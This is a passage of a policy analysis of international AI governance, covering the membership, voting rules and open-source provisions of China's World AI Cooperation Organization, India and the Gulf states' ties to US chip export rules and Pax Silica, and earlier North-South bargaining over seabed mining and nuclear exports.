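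Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. Representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference that followed the ceremony, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

Dominica signed on July 30, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six relied on their diplomats in China. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38, only one more than at the end of July. That figure comes from Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), a personal post that relays the briefing and does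 not name the additional country.

China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to the same briefing. Chinese officials already call the signatories founding members, but the agreement takes effect only after three countries ratify it. The spokesperson described China as taking the lead, which suggests that few other countries, if any, had ratified it by then. So in November WAICO probably did not yet exist in law, and most of its "members" had only signed the agreement.

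### What the agreement allows

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centered AI available to all, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to deal with AI's risks collectively. Like the Rio statement, the agreement covers only civilian AI.

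WAICO's functions are mostly practical. It is supposed to match members that need AI products with members that can supply them, help with capacity building, and support the UN's work on AI. It is also supposed to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

WAICO has the task of encouraging "joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem," which does not oblige any member to publish a model. "Ecosystem" could also mean several things, from shared code and datasets to a website for downloading weights, so a government that dislikes open weights could support the clause by sharing software tools. The BRICS leaders also used the verb "encourage" in Rio, which left them about as much discretion.

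The safety provisions are just as general. Members are to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, but Magliveras mentions no test that a model must pass and no rule for cases where safety and openness conflict. SESEC adds that WAICO respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity." A member could cite these principles against any attempt to restrict what its companies publish.

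WAICO therefore could not currently stop the release of a model. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let it license models, inspect them or punish developers. It would also have no authority over the largest American developers, because the United States has not signed.

Magliveras nonetheless thinks WAICO could produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. This seems optimistic, because aligning governments' existing rules is a much weaker role than making rules for them, and he cites no article that would oblige members to obey WAICO's guidelines. A member that objected could also withdraw with a year's notice. He also suggests that WAICO's work could become a cornerstone of a UN legal instrument if governments asked the Scientific Panel to draft one. They would first have to change the panel's mandate, which limits it to non-prescriptive reports.

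Standards are a more realistic way for WAICO to influence model releases. It could recommend a way to classify models by risk, which members could then write into their own laws. Those laws might also ban publishing the weights of models in the highest class. Each government would keep the legal power to stop a release, but the governments would use that power in the same way.

At least one Chinese institute already expects something like this. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute expects WAICO to help coordinate rules for classifying large models by risk. The institute also describes a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure, and joint responses to deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks. These functions go well beyond what Magliveras finds in the agreement, so they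 are better evidence of Chinese ambitions for WAICO than of its powers.

### Votes and money

WAICO has only two organs. A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a committee on open models without amending the agreement.

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can use a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend. Unlike in BRICS, a single member cannot block a decision indefinitely. In an organization of 29, at least 20 members would have to attend, so a decision would need at least 14 votes. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.

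If all 37 countries on SESEC's list ratified the agreement and voted, a decision would need 25 votes, and 13 countries could block it. The 13 African signatories could therefore block a decision on their own, while the seven BRICS signatories would need six allies. Magliveras mentions no veto for China, which makes WAICO formally much more equal than the US-Chinese council that Scher and colleagues propose. But WAICO also has much less to decide, and an African majority in a vote would not give anyone control over a Chinese company.

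The voting rule would work badly if the organization had very few members. With three members, two would form a quorum. Magliveras warns that one vote could then carry a decision, although this would happen only if the other country present abstained. If few governments follow China in ratifying, China and one partner could run the organization in its first months and shape its rules of procedure before most signatories become members.

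Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. This should keep membership cheap for most African signatories.

WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, and can earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve each contribution, and donors may not distort the organization's purposes. Even so, a Chinese AI company could in principle help fund the organization that recommends technical standards for its products and introduces it to customers.

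### How many members of each bloc signed

SESEC lists 16 signatories in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Other sources support much of this list. China's foreign ministry names six of the original 29 signatories. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, adds Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters, adds Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela.

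| Group | Signatories | Share | Some of the absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS members | 7 of 11 | 64% | India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| BRICS partner countries | 6 of 10 | 60% | Bolivia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda |
| African Union | 13 of 55 | 24% | Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| G77, including China | 30 of 134 | 22% | India, Iraq, Singapore, Uruguay |

The 38th member could raise some of these counts by one, but the overall pattern would be the same. A clear majority of BRICS members have signed, while more than three-quarters of the members of both the AU and the G77 have not.

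The seven BRICS signatories are Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Magliveras cites a suggestion that WAICO could be seen as an offshoot of BRICS and its Rio statement. The membership gives this only limited support, because four BRICS members have not signed, including India, the bloc's most populous, and 30 of the 37 signatories are not BRICS members. WAICO looks more like a Chinese project that many BRICS governments were willing to join.

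Thirteen African countries had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026, including only 12 of the 52 countries that signed the Kigali declaration. The thirteenth, Tanzania, did not sign in Kigali. Rwanda, which hosted the Kigali summit, has not joined WAICO. Experience with AI policy does not explain very well which countries signed either. Of the six African countries that had their own AI strategies before the AU adopted one, only Algeria and Senegal signed the WAICO agreement.

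Iraq and Uruguay, the last two chairs of the G77, are not members either, although Xi presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. The G77 can still work with WAICO, but their absence means Beijing cannot present WAICO's decisions as the position of developing countries in general.

SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Without India, however, the signatories have only about 40% of the world's people, and more than a third of those people live in China. SESEC also notes that most of the signatories have limited technological capabilities, so China would supply most of what the organization offers.

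The low shares could still rise. The agreement is open to every state and sets no entry requirements beyond the Council's approval, and small foreign ministries may want to see a budget and a work program before they join. But by November, governments that felt strongly about joining had had several months to do so, and hardly any joined after July.

### Reasons for joining or staying out

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, is one of the few leaders of member countries to have publicly explained their decision to join. Xinhua reports that he praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and has no frontier AI developer, so an early seat in such an institution could be worth having even if it leads to nothing.

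Access to technology is probably a stronger motive for most of the others. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová argues that WAICO appeals to governments because it may give them AI capabilities they lack. She adds that frequent changes in American policy, such as those to the rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the steadier partner. Anthropic had to withdraw two models only a month before the signing, which supports her point.

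Blablová is less impressed by what WAICO has done so far, describing it as mostly a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. If she is right, a government that has good bilateral relations with China would gain little by joining and might lose little by waiting. That could explain many of the absences without any disagreement over AI.

A government can also join WAICO without choosing China over the West. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have both signed the WAICO agreement and joined the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to that partnership, oriented toward developing countries.

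Outside commentators have given only partly convincing explanations for why the biggest absentees, the United States and the EU countries, stayed out. Rivalry with China and Washington's rejection of global AI governance in general explain more of the US absence than opposition to AI regulation, the reason given by Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, because WAICO has no power to regulate anyone. Ludovika and Magliveras both point out that the European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, but EU countries could keep those rules as members, so the act alone doesn't explain their absence.

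In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, suggests a better reason for European reluctance. He argues that China uses the language of sovereignty to protect state control of information, and that WAICO can normalize this approach by training officials, setting standards and building networks. WAICO would not need binding powers to do this. However, the danger he describes lies in how governments use AI, and would exist whether the models were open or closed.

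India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have technology partnerships with the United States that they might not want to risk, and India is also a rival of China. Egypt's reasons for not signing are less obvious. Ethiopia and South Africa, the only other countries that belong to BRICS, the G77 and the AU, both signed.

### What membership says about openness

Governments can use Chinese open-weight models without joining WAICO. Singapore has not signed, but its national AI program builds on Qwen, and it gets the weights on the same terms as signatories such as Pakistan and Zambia.

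China cannot reward its fellow members with models it has already given to everyone, so WAICO has to attract governments with things they cannot download, such as training, computing power, joint projects and good relations with Beijing. A signature is therefore better evidence that a government wants Chinese help than that it believes in open weights. WAICO's service for matching supply with demand would work equally well for closed products, including cloud services and surveillance systems.

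A government can stay out of WAICO without opposing open models. Rwanda hosted the summit that produced Africa's promise on open models. Most G77 members accepted the 2025 definition of freely usable AI models as digital public goods but have not joined WAICO.

Each signatory accepted an agreement that favors an open-source ecosystem and non-discriminatory development. If the signatories were later asked to support a ban on publishing model weights, opponents of the ban could cite that text to them. The signatories could reply that the agreement also commits them to safe AI and never mentions a right to publish.

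### China's interest in open models

Xi made open-source AI a main theme of his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. According to the economist Alicia García Herrero, he urged the world to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he contrasted this with American dominance, saying that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance. He also promised AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centers with other regions, and an AI weather warning system.

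China makes similar offers at the UN. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, an informal circle of UN delegations. The group cannot make binding decisions, but it lets China discuss training and cooperation with developing countries without first negotiating a text among all 134 members of the G77. Zambia later became one of WAICO's original signatories. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

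China also has a commercial interest in openness. García Herrero argues that its leaders want open-weight systems to become the global default. American companies charge high prices for closed models and try to keep customers on their platforms, which will be harder if good Chinese models are free to download, especially in poorer countries, where cost matters more than a small difference in performance. Blablová adds that Chinese principles on AI governance may spread more through the models than through anything WAICO publishes.

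The Zhongjiao institute presents the same policy as generous. It describes Qwen and DeepSeek as available to everyone without geopolitical conditions, and American open models as conditional tools for tying users to American products. This contrast is exaggerated, because the White House AI plan, which the institute cites as a source of controls on weights, encouraged American developers to publish open-weight models. A Chinese developer that publishes one model is also not committed to publishing the next.

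The developers might have good reasons to stop releasing open weights. García Herrero mainly warns that open weights take away the power to charge for a model, since any company with enough hardware can offer the same one more cheaply. Competition among Chinese developers has already pushed prices very low, and investors have sold technology shares even as the models improved. She concludes that the companies expected to carry China's ambitions may lack the money to keep up. Without any government order, a company in that position could sell access to its best model and publish only an older or smaller one, as Meta does.

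Countries that rely on these models would then lose access to the newest weights, with no release authority involved. WAICO's open-source clause would not help them, because it does not require China or its companies to keep releasing them.

### If Beijing restricts its strongest models

The government limits that Beijing was reportedly considering in September 2026 would have larger diplomatic effects than a company's decision. WAICO has no function that would prevent such limits, and the agreement's respect for sovereignty would make it harder for other members to complain.

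Beijing could use safety arguments to justify closing some models. Blablová mentions studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak," or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She hopes that WAICO will encourage more rigorous testing, which could improve the models without closing them. But better testing might also show that a particular model is too dangerous to publish. The Zhongjiao institute praises open source, but it lists models that could enable biological weapons among the subjects on which China and the United States could still cooperate.

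Such limits would considerably change the coalition around open weights. An international ban on open weights would hurt China more than any other member. But if China had already told its companies to keep their best models private, a ban would do it little harm and would stop competitors elsewhere from taking over the market those companies had left. The poorer signatories would still want the weights and would have enough votes to block a WAICO decision in favor of a ban, but they could not make China publish anything.

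Even then, China might reject a release authority. Under its own rules, Beijing would decide which models were too dangerous and could reverse its decisions. An international authority would make those decisions instead, and would probably want foreign inspectors to examine Chinese models. That would be hard to reconcile with the emphasis on sovereignty in every Chinese proposal since 2023.

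## India and the Gulf states between BRICS and US technology partnerships

India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are three of the four BRICS members that stayed out of WAICO, and all three seek advanced AI chips from the United States. They have more to gain from American technology than most other members because they have the money or the engineers to use it and good enough relations with Washington to get it. A coalition of developing countries on model releases would be much weaker without them. Any one of them could also block a joint BRICS position.

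### A declaration that the United States and China both endorsed

India's best claim to speak for developing countries on AI comes from hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), representatives of more than 100 countries attended, and the organizers called it the first global AI summit in the Global South. India used the summit to shift attention from AI's risks to spreading its benefits.

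India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. An earlier copy, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18)* (2026), lists 87 countries, so Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala evidently joined late. The United States, China and every BRICS member except South Africa endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of the African Union's 55 members did.

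Endorsing the declaration committed governments to very little. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The participants took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote access to "foundational AI resources," but they called the charter non-binding. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document does not imply support for it.

The New Delhi text deals with openness in one sentence, which says that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate," can help AI systems spread and adapt. This is weaker than the Rio statement, in which the BRICS leaders at least encouraged open-source development. The New Delhi sentence also refers to open-source applications rather than models, so a government could support a free farming app that runs on a closed American model and still be consistent with the text.

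The wording on access is somewhat stronger. The participants recognized the importance of affordable AI resources for "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI." Like the Rio statement, this includes the ability to develop AI, but the BRICS leaders had called that ability a right.

On security, the participants favored "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They did not mention the United Nations, which the BRICS leaders had put at the center of AI governance, and they proposed no limits on powerful models. These omissions probably explain why the United States could endorse the text in the same week that Michael Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

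Fortune (2026) reported that many had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some of them left with mixed feelings. India did get Washington and Beijing to endorse the same document. But neither had to give anything up, so the declaration is weak evidence that India could broker an agreement on model releases.

### Pax Silica and its members from the developing world

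On February 20, as the summit was ending, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) presents the move as part of repairing relations after disputes over trade and energy. *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026) likewise argues that it helped renew the two countries' technology relationship after a turbulent 2025.

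The founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies on which members should work together. The signatories said they would try to provide "access to trusted partners to the full stack of technological advancements" in AI. They also wanted to cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control."

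Pax Silica therefore combines access with restriction, as a release authority might, but partners must first be trusted. Three months after India joined Pax Silica, the G77 asked for "non-discriminatory" access to foundational models. India belongs to both groups and has accepted both principles. It could argue that the American offer is a practical start and the G77's request a long-term aim, but a country Washington does not trust would probably see a contradiction.

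ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of the declaration by August 2026. At least ten G77 members have joined.

| Date | Step | BRICS or G77 members known to have taken part |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration | Singapore |
| January 2026 | Two Gulf states join | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India joins | India |
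| By November 2026 | Further countries join | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Philippines |
| June 2026 | 35 governments sign a separate statement on AI | Bahrain, Qatar, United Arab Emirates and others |
| November 2026 | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration | India, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |

Qatar signed on to Pax Silica on January 12, and the Emirates followed within days, according to The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* names most of the countries that joined later, which include Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan is also a BRICS partner country and signed the WAICO agreement, so at least one government has joined both the American and the Chinese organization. Saudi Arabia was not on the list of members in June,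 according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

India and the United States signed a separate AI statement when India joined. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that the two countries rejected the "paralysis of fear" and promised to align their regulatory systems. The June *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, similarly argues for "pro-innovation" regulation. Its signatories wanted to advance trusted AI models, "including both open and closed-source models."

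That phrase treats open models as a normal part of an American-led AI economy, though it doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, sees AI as an economic driver rather than a technology to constrain, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). For now, partnership with Washington gives India and the Emirates another reason to oppose a release authority.

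The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 could eventually change this. Its signatories want to draw up a joint list of critical technologies and supply chains that need more protection. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they plan five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. If they put the weights of highly capable models on the list, India and the Emirates would be helping to protect those weights from other BRICS members.

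Pax Silica is not yet strong enough to force that choice, so India can sign its declarations and still send ministers to Shanghai. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but acknowledges criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States.

### American rules on chips and model weights

Binding US export rules matter more to these countries than the declarations do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign buyers need a license for advanced chips.

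For a time, the United States also had a rule on exporting AI model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere and to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the weight control exempted every open-weight model and every closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

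So a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, the act that a release authority would regulate. The second exemption also loosened the rule as open models improved, because a strong enough Chinese release would have freed some closed American models from licensing.

The Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a ruling for Congress, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce has since formally repealed it, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The repeal should have ended the control on model weights too, unless Commerce kept it elsewhere in its regulations. The US government presumably has other ways to restrict a model, though, since it cut off foreign access to two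 Anthropic models in June 2026, when it was not enforcing the rule.

The newest chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restored older license requirements for three groups of countries that Washington considers risky. It also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because chips might be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States can still supply their own operations there without a license if the exporter reports the sale, but a Brazilian company now needs a license to import the same chips.

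The rule applies to Brazil and Indonesia, BRICS members that signed the WAICO agreement. But it does not look like a punishment for signing, because it also applies to Singapore, which did not join WAICO and was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Singapore's case should worry India and the Emirates more than Brazil's or Indonesia's, because Pax Silica promised access and membership did not protect Singapore from a new restriction less than a year later.

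India is not on the new list, and since 2018 it has belonged to Group A:5, a category of close partners in the export rules. Indian companies therefore face no general license requirement for these chips. But BIS requires a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, as its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. The November rule extends this requirement to data centers that rent out "significant" computing power to such companies.

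These restrictions would limit what BRICS members could do together. If India or the UAE joined China's proposed open-source AI zone and trained a model with a Chinese company in a domestic data center that uses American chips, the project would probably need permission from the US government.

### The exemption for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has easier access to American chips than Saudi Arabia, but not easier than India, and the conditions on its access are the most visible of the three. In May 2025, it agreed with the United States on a framework for AI cooperation. In 2026, BIS moved it into Group A:5 and dropped the license requirement for advanced chips going to Emirati government agencies and companies on an approved list. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on July 10.

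The approved companies are G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI group, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American firms, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Everyone else in the country, including state-owned corporations, still needs a license unless BIS adds them to the list. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

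BIS gave political reasons for the change, praising the UAE for helping to counter Iran and for its role in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign in the Iran war. The United States therefore gave one BRICS member easier access to AI chips partly because it had helped against another, which shows how American technology could divide the bloc.

The Emirates has also offered to let others check how it uses the chips. In February 2026, G42 proposed a system that would continuously track the location, control and authorized use of American chips in its data centers, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The Emirati government offered a similar platform to the other Pax Silica members in June. These proposals are much closer to the monitoring in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues than to the Rio statement's language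 of sovereignty. An Emirati objection in principle to outside inspection would therefore not be very convincing, though the government might accept American inspectors more readily than international ones.

Saudi Arabia has to rely on individual approvals because it is still in a group of countries that need a license and has no list of exempt buyers like the Emirates'. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave G42 the same allowance.

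### Models made in India and the Gulf

All three countries have published the weights of some of their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, started releasing its Falcon models in 2023. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, has published training data and code as well as weights for its K2 family, which would count as open source even in the strict sense.

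India's government funds AI development mainly through the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, which gives researchers and companies subsidized access to chips. One beneficiary, Sarvam AI, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the February summit and later published their weights. Saudi Arabia has been less open with its models. It published a small version of its Arabic model ALLaM, but the larger version was closed when Humain launched a chatbot based on it in August 2025.

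These developers have also depended on other companies' open weights. K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model, was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, and Sarvam built an earlier model on one from Mistral. The developers have since trained models from scratch, but a ban on publishing the strongest weights would still remove a useful source of material and ideas.

None of these models is at the frontier, so an authority concerned only with the most dangerous systems would probably let India and the Gulf states continue to publish such models, but a stricter one would not. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would have prohibited Falcon 180B, a model the Emirates published in 2023. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of training compute is six times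 the product of these two numbers, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

### What guaranteed access would be worth

Suppose a release authority promised each country access to the strongest models in return for accepting limits on publication. The authority would have no models of its own, so countries could rely on the promise only to the extent that the developers and their governments were obliged to provide access. A copy of the weights in a secure national data center would be much safer for a country than an account on an American server, but harder for the authority to control.

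| Country | Access to US chips in late 2026 | Main gain from a guarantee | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No general license requirement | Protection if Washington cuts off a model | New open weights for its companies to adapt |
| United Arab Emirates | No license for government agencies and approved companies | Access that does not expire or depend on one ally | Freedom to train and publish large models |
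| Saudi Arabia | Individual licenses | Terms as good as its neighbor's | Less at present, since it keeps its larger model closed |

India probably has the most to gain from a guarantee of access to AI models. It has a huge number of potential users and no frontier model of its own, and a guarantee would make it less vulnerable to changes in American policy. It would also have the most to lose if the guarantee covered only paid access to closed models, because open weights let its companies serve local languages cheaply. An Indian government would have good reason to demand weights for domestic use or an exemption for models below the frontier.

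The Emirates needs a guarantee less urgently because it already has chips and close ties to American companies. It might care more about the authority's rules on training, because it wants to host large data centers and build models in them. Saudi Arabia would give up less than either and currently has weaker formal access, so the authority's sponsors could probably win it over with smaller concessions. The same may now be true of Brazil and Indonesia, which lost some of their access to chips in November.

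### Contacts on both sides, or a divided coalition

Countries with ties to both the United States and China could help a coalition of developing countries. India and the Emirates could explain the coalition's demands to Washington, since they meet American officials regularly in Pax Silica. The Emirates' experience with tracking chips could help solve verification problems, which often make agreements of this kind fail. El Salvador, another Pax Silica member, co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue. These governments also have an interest in a compromise, since a complete break between American and Chinese technology would force them to choose between the two.

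Countries benefit individually from working with the United States. It can offer India, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia separate terms without conceding anything to Ethiopia or Bolivia, and each has a reason to accept before the others do. In the same week of November 2026, news came that India and the Emirates had signed a new technology declaration with the United States, and Washington imposed chip license requirements on Brazil and Indonesia. India, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Indonesia are supposed to negotiate as one bloc alongside China, Russia and Iran, which have far worse access to American technology.

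The splitting argument is stronger when a negotiation involves chips or models, because the contacts would then become channels for private offers. India and the Emirates could weaken a common position without openly opposing it, by asking for softer wording until the text committed nobody to anything. This might leave little trace, as the New Delhi Declaration's omission of China's open-source zone shows, although nobody has established that India or the Emirates caused that omission.

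This has not yet happened over a release authority, mainly because the Trump administration opposes one too. India can currently please Washington while defending its policy space. A US-led forum like the one Sam Altman proposed, which would offer access in exchange for compliance, would be the difficult case. The Emirates would probably be among the first to join. Joining would be harder for India, which would have to explain to the G77 why it had accepted a system that excluded many of the group's members.

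The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, a few weeks after G42's and Core42's chip approval is due to expire. If the two companies are then waiting for a Commerce Department decision, Emirati diplomats will have a strong reason not to sign anything that criticizes American controls.

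## Earlier bargaining over restricted technology: seabed mining, nuclear exports, medicines and pathogens

Separate offers to individual countries, similar to the US chip deals with the Emirates, have weakened coalitions of developing countries before. These countries have bargained as a group over deep seabed mining, nuclear exports, patented medicines and dangerous pathogens, and obtained favorable wording in all four cases. Industrial states later rewrote the seabed text and bypassed the nuclear one. The medicines coalition did better, and the pathogens coalition is still negotiating.

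### Deep seabed mining

Parts of the deep ocean floor hold nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1970s, only companies from a few industrial countries were close to being able to mine them. Developing countries wanted a share of the proceeds, and those that exported the same metals, such as Zambia, feared that prices would fall. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind." The phrase is now in Article 136 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (International Seabed Authority, *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement*, 2025).

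The G77 demanded an international authority that would control all mining in this area, do some of the mining itself and obtain the technology for it. The group made up a large majority of the roughly 150 countries at the conference. It also benefited because the treaty covered more than mining and would guarantee naval powers passage through straits. Mining companies also had reason to want an agreement, since they needed secure legal title to a site before investing in it.

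The 1982 Convention gave the G77 most of what it wanted. It provided for the International Seabed Authority and the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise. Every private miner had to promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked. Developing countries with their own mining plans had a similar right to the technology. The transfers were mandatory, but they were sales on "fair and reasonable commercial terms," which are less generous than the "concessional and preferential terms" that G77 ministers requested for technology in 2025.

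In January 1982 Ronald Reagan set out his conditions for accepting a Law of the Sea treaty (Reagan Library, 1982). He wanted no mandatory transfer of private technology, and a decision-making role that protected the interests and financial contributions of participating states. The conference adopted the Convention on April 30 without meeting these conditions. On July 9 Reagan said he had returned to the talks to correct "unacceptable elements" in the mining rules, and announced that the United States would not sign (Reagan Library, 1982). Doug Bandow (1982), a former deputy US representative at the talks, called the treaty an "avaricious grab" for the industrial countries' resources, money and technology.

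Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and most other industrial states put off ratifying. Several passed their own mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. By November 1993 the Convention had 60 ratifications, nearly all from developing countries, which was enough for it to take effect a year later. The seabed authority the G77 had sought would then start without most of the states that could fund it or mine the seabed.

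The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks about this since 1990. They led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must make it available to the Enterprise on request, at commercial prices | Developing countries buy it on the open market or form joint ventures |
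| The Enterprise | Member states must fund its first mine | No duty to fund it, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Output | Limits that protect producers on land | No limits, but a fund to help developing countries that suffer serious losses |
| Votes in the Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus first, then two-thirds, unless a majority in any one chamber objects |

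The change in the last row took away the advantage of numbers. The Council has 36 members, which vote in four chambers. Major consumers of the metals, the biggest investors in seabed mining and major exporters have four seats each, so three investor countries, a majority of their chamber, can block a decision that the other 33 members support. The agreement also reserved a consumer seat for the country with the world's largest economy in 1994, the United States, if it ever joined.

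Rejecting a mining application became especially hard. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, oppose it. If the Council does nothing within the time limit, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

The developing countries kept the common heritage principle, the Authority itself and a claim to a share of future revenue. They also got nearly universal membership, since 169 states and the European Union are now party to the Convention, though the United States is not. As of 2025 the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining, so there was no mining revenue to share. That April, Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

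Weak leverage explains only part of the G77's retreat. The General Assembly itself cited a "growing reliance on market principles," and by 1994 many developing countries had lost interest in state-run mining companies. Metal prices had also been lower than expected, so the G77 was giving up rights over an industry that did not exist. But the lack of an industry also meant that the industrial states lost little by staying out of the treaty for 12 years.

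### Nuclear exports

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was a bargain over technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognized their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and committed all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

In 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear explosive. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. They and several other suppliers published guidelines in 1978 and later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members promised "restraint" in selling technology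 for uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, which can produce reactor fuel or the material for a bomb.

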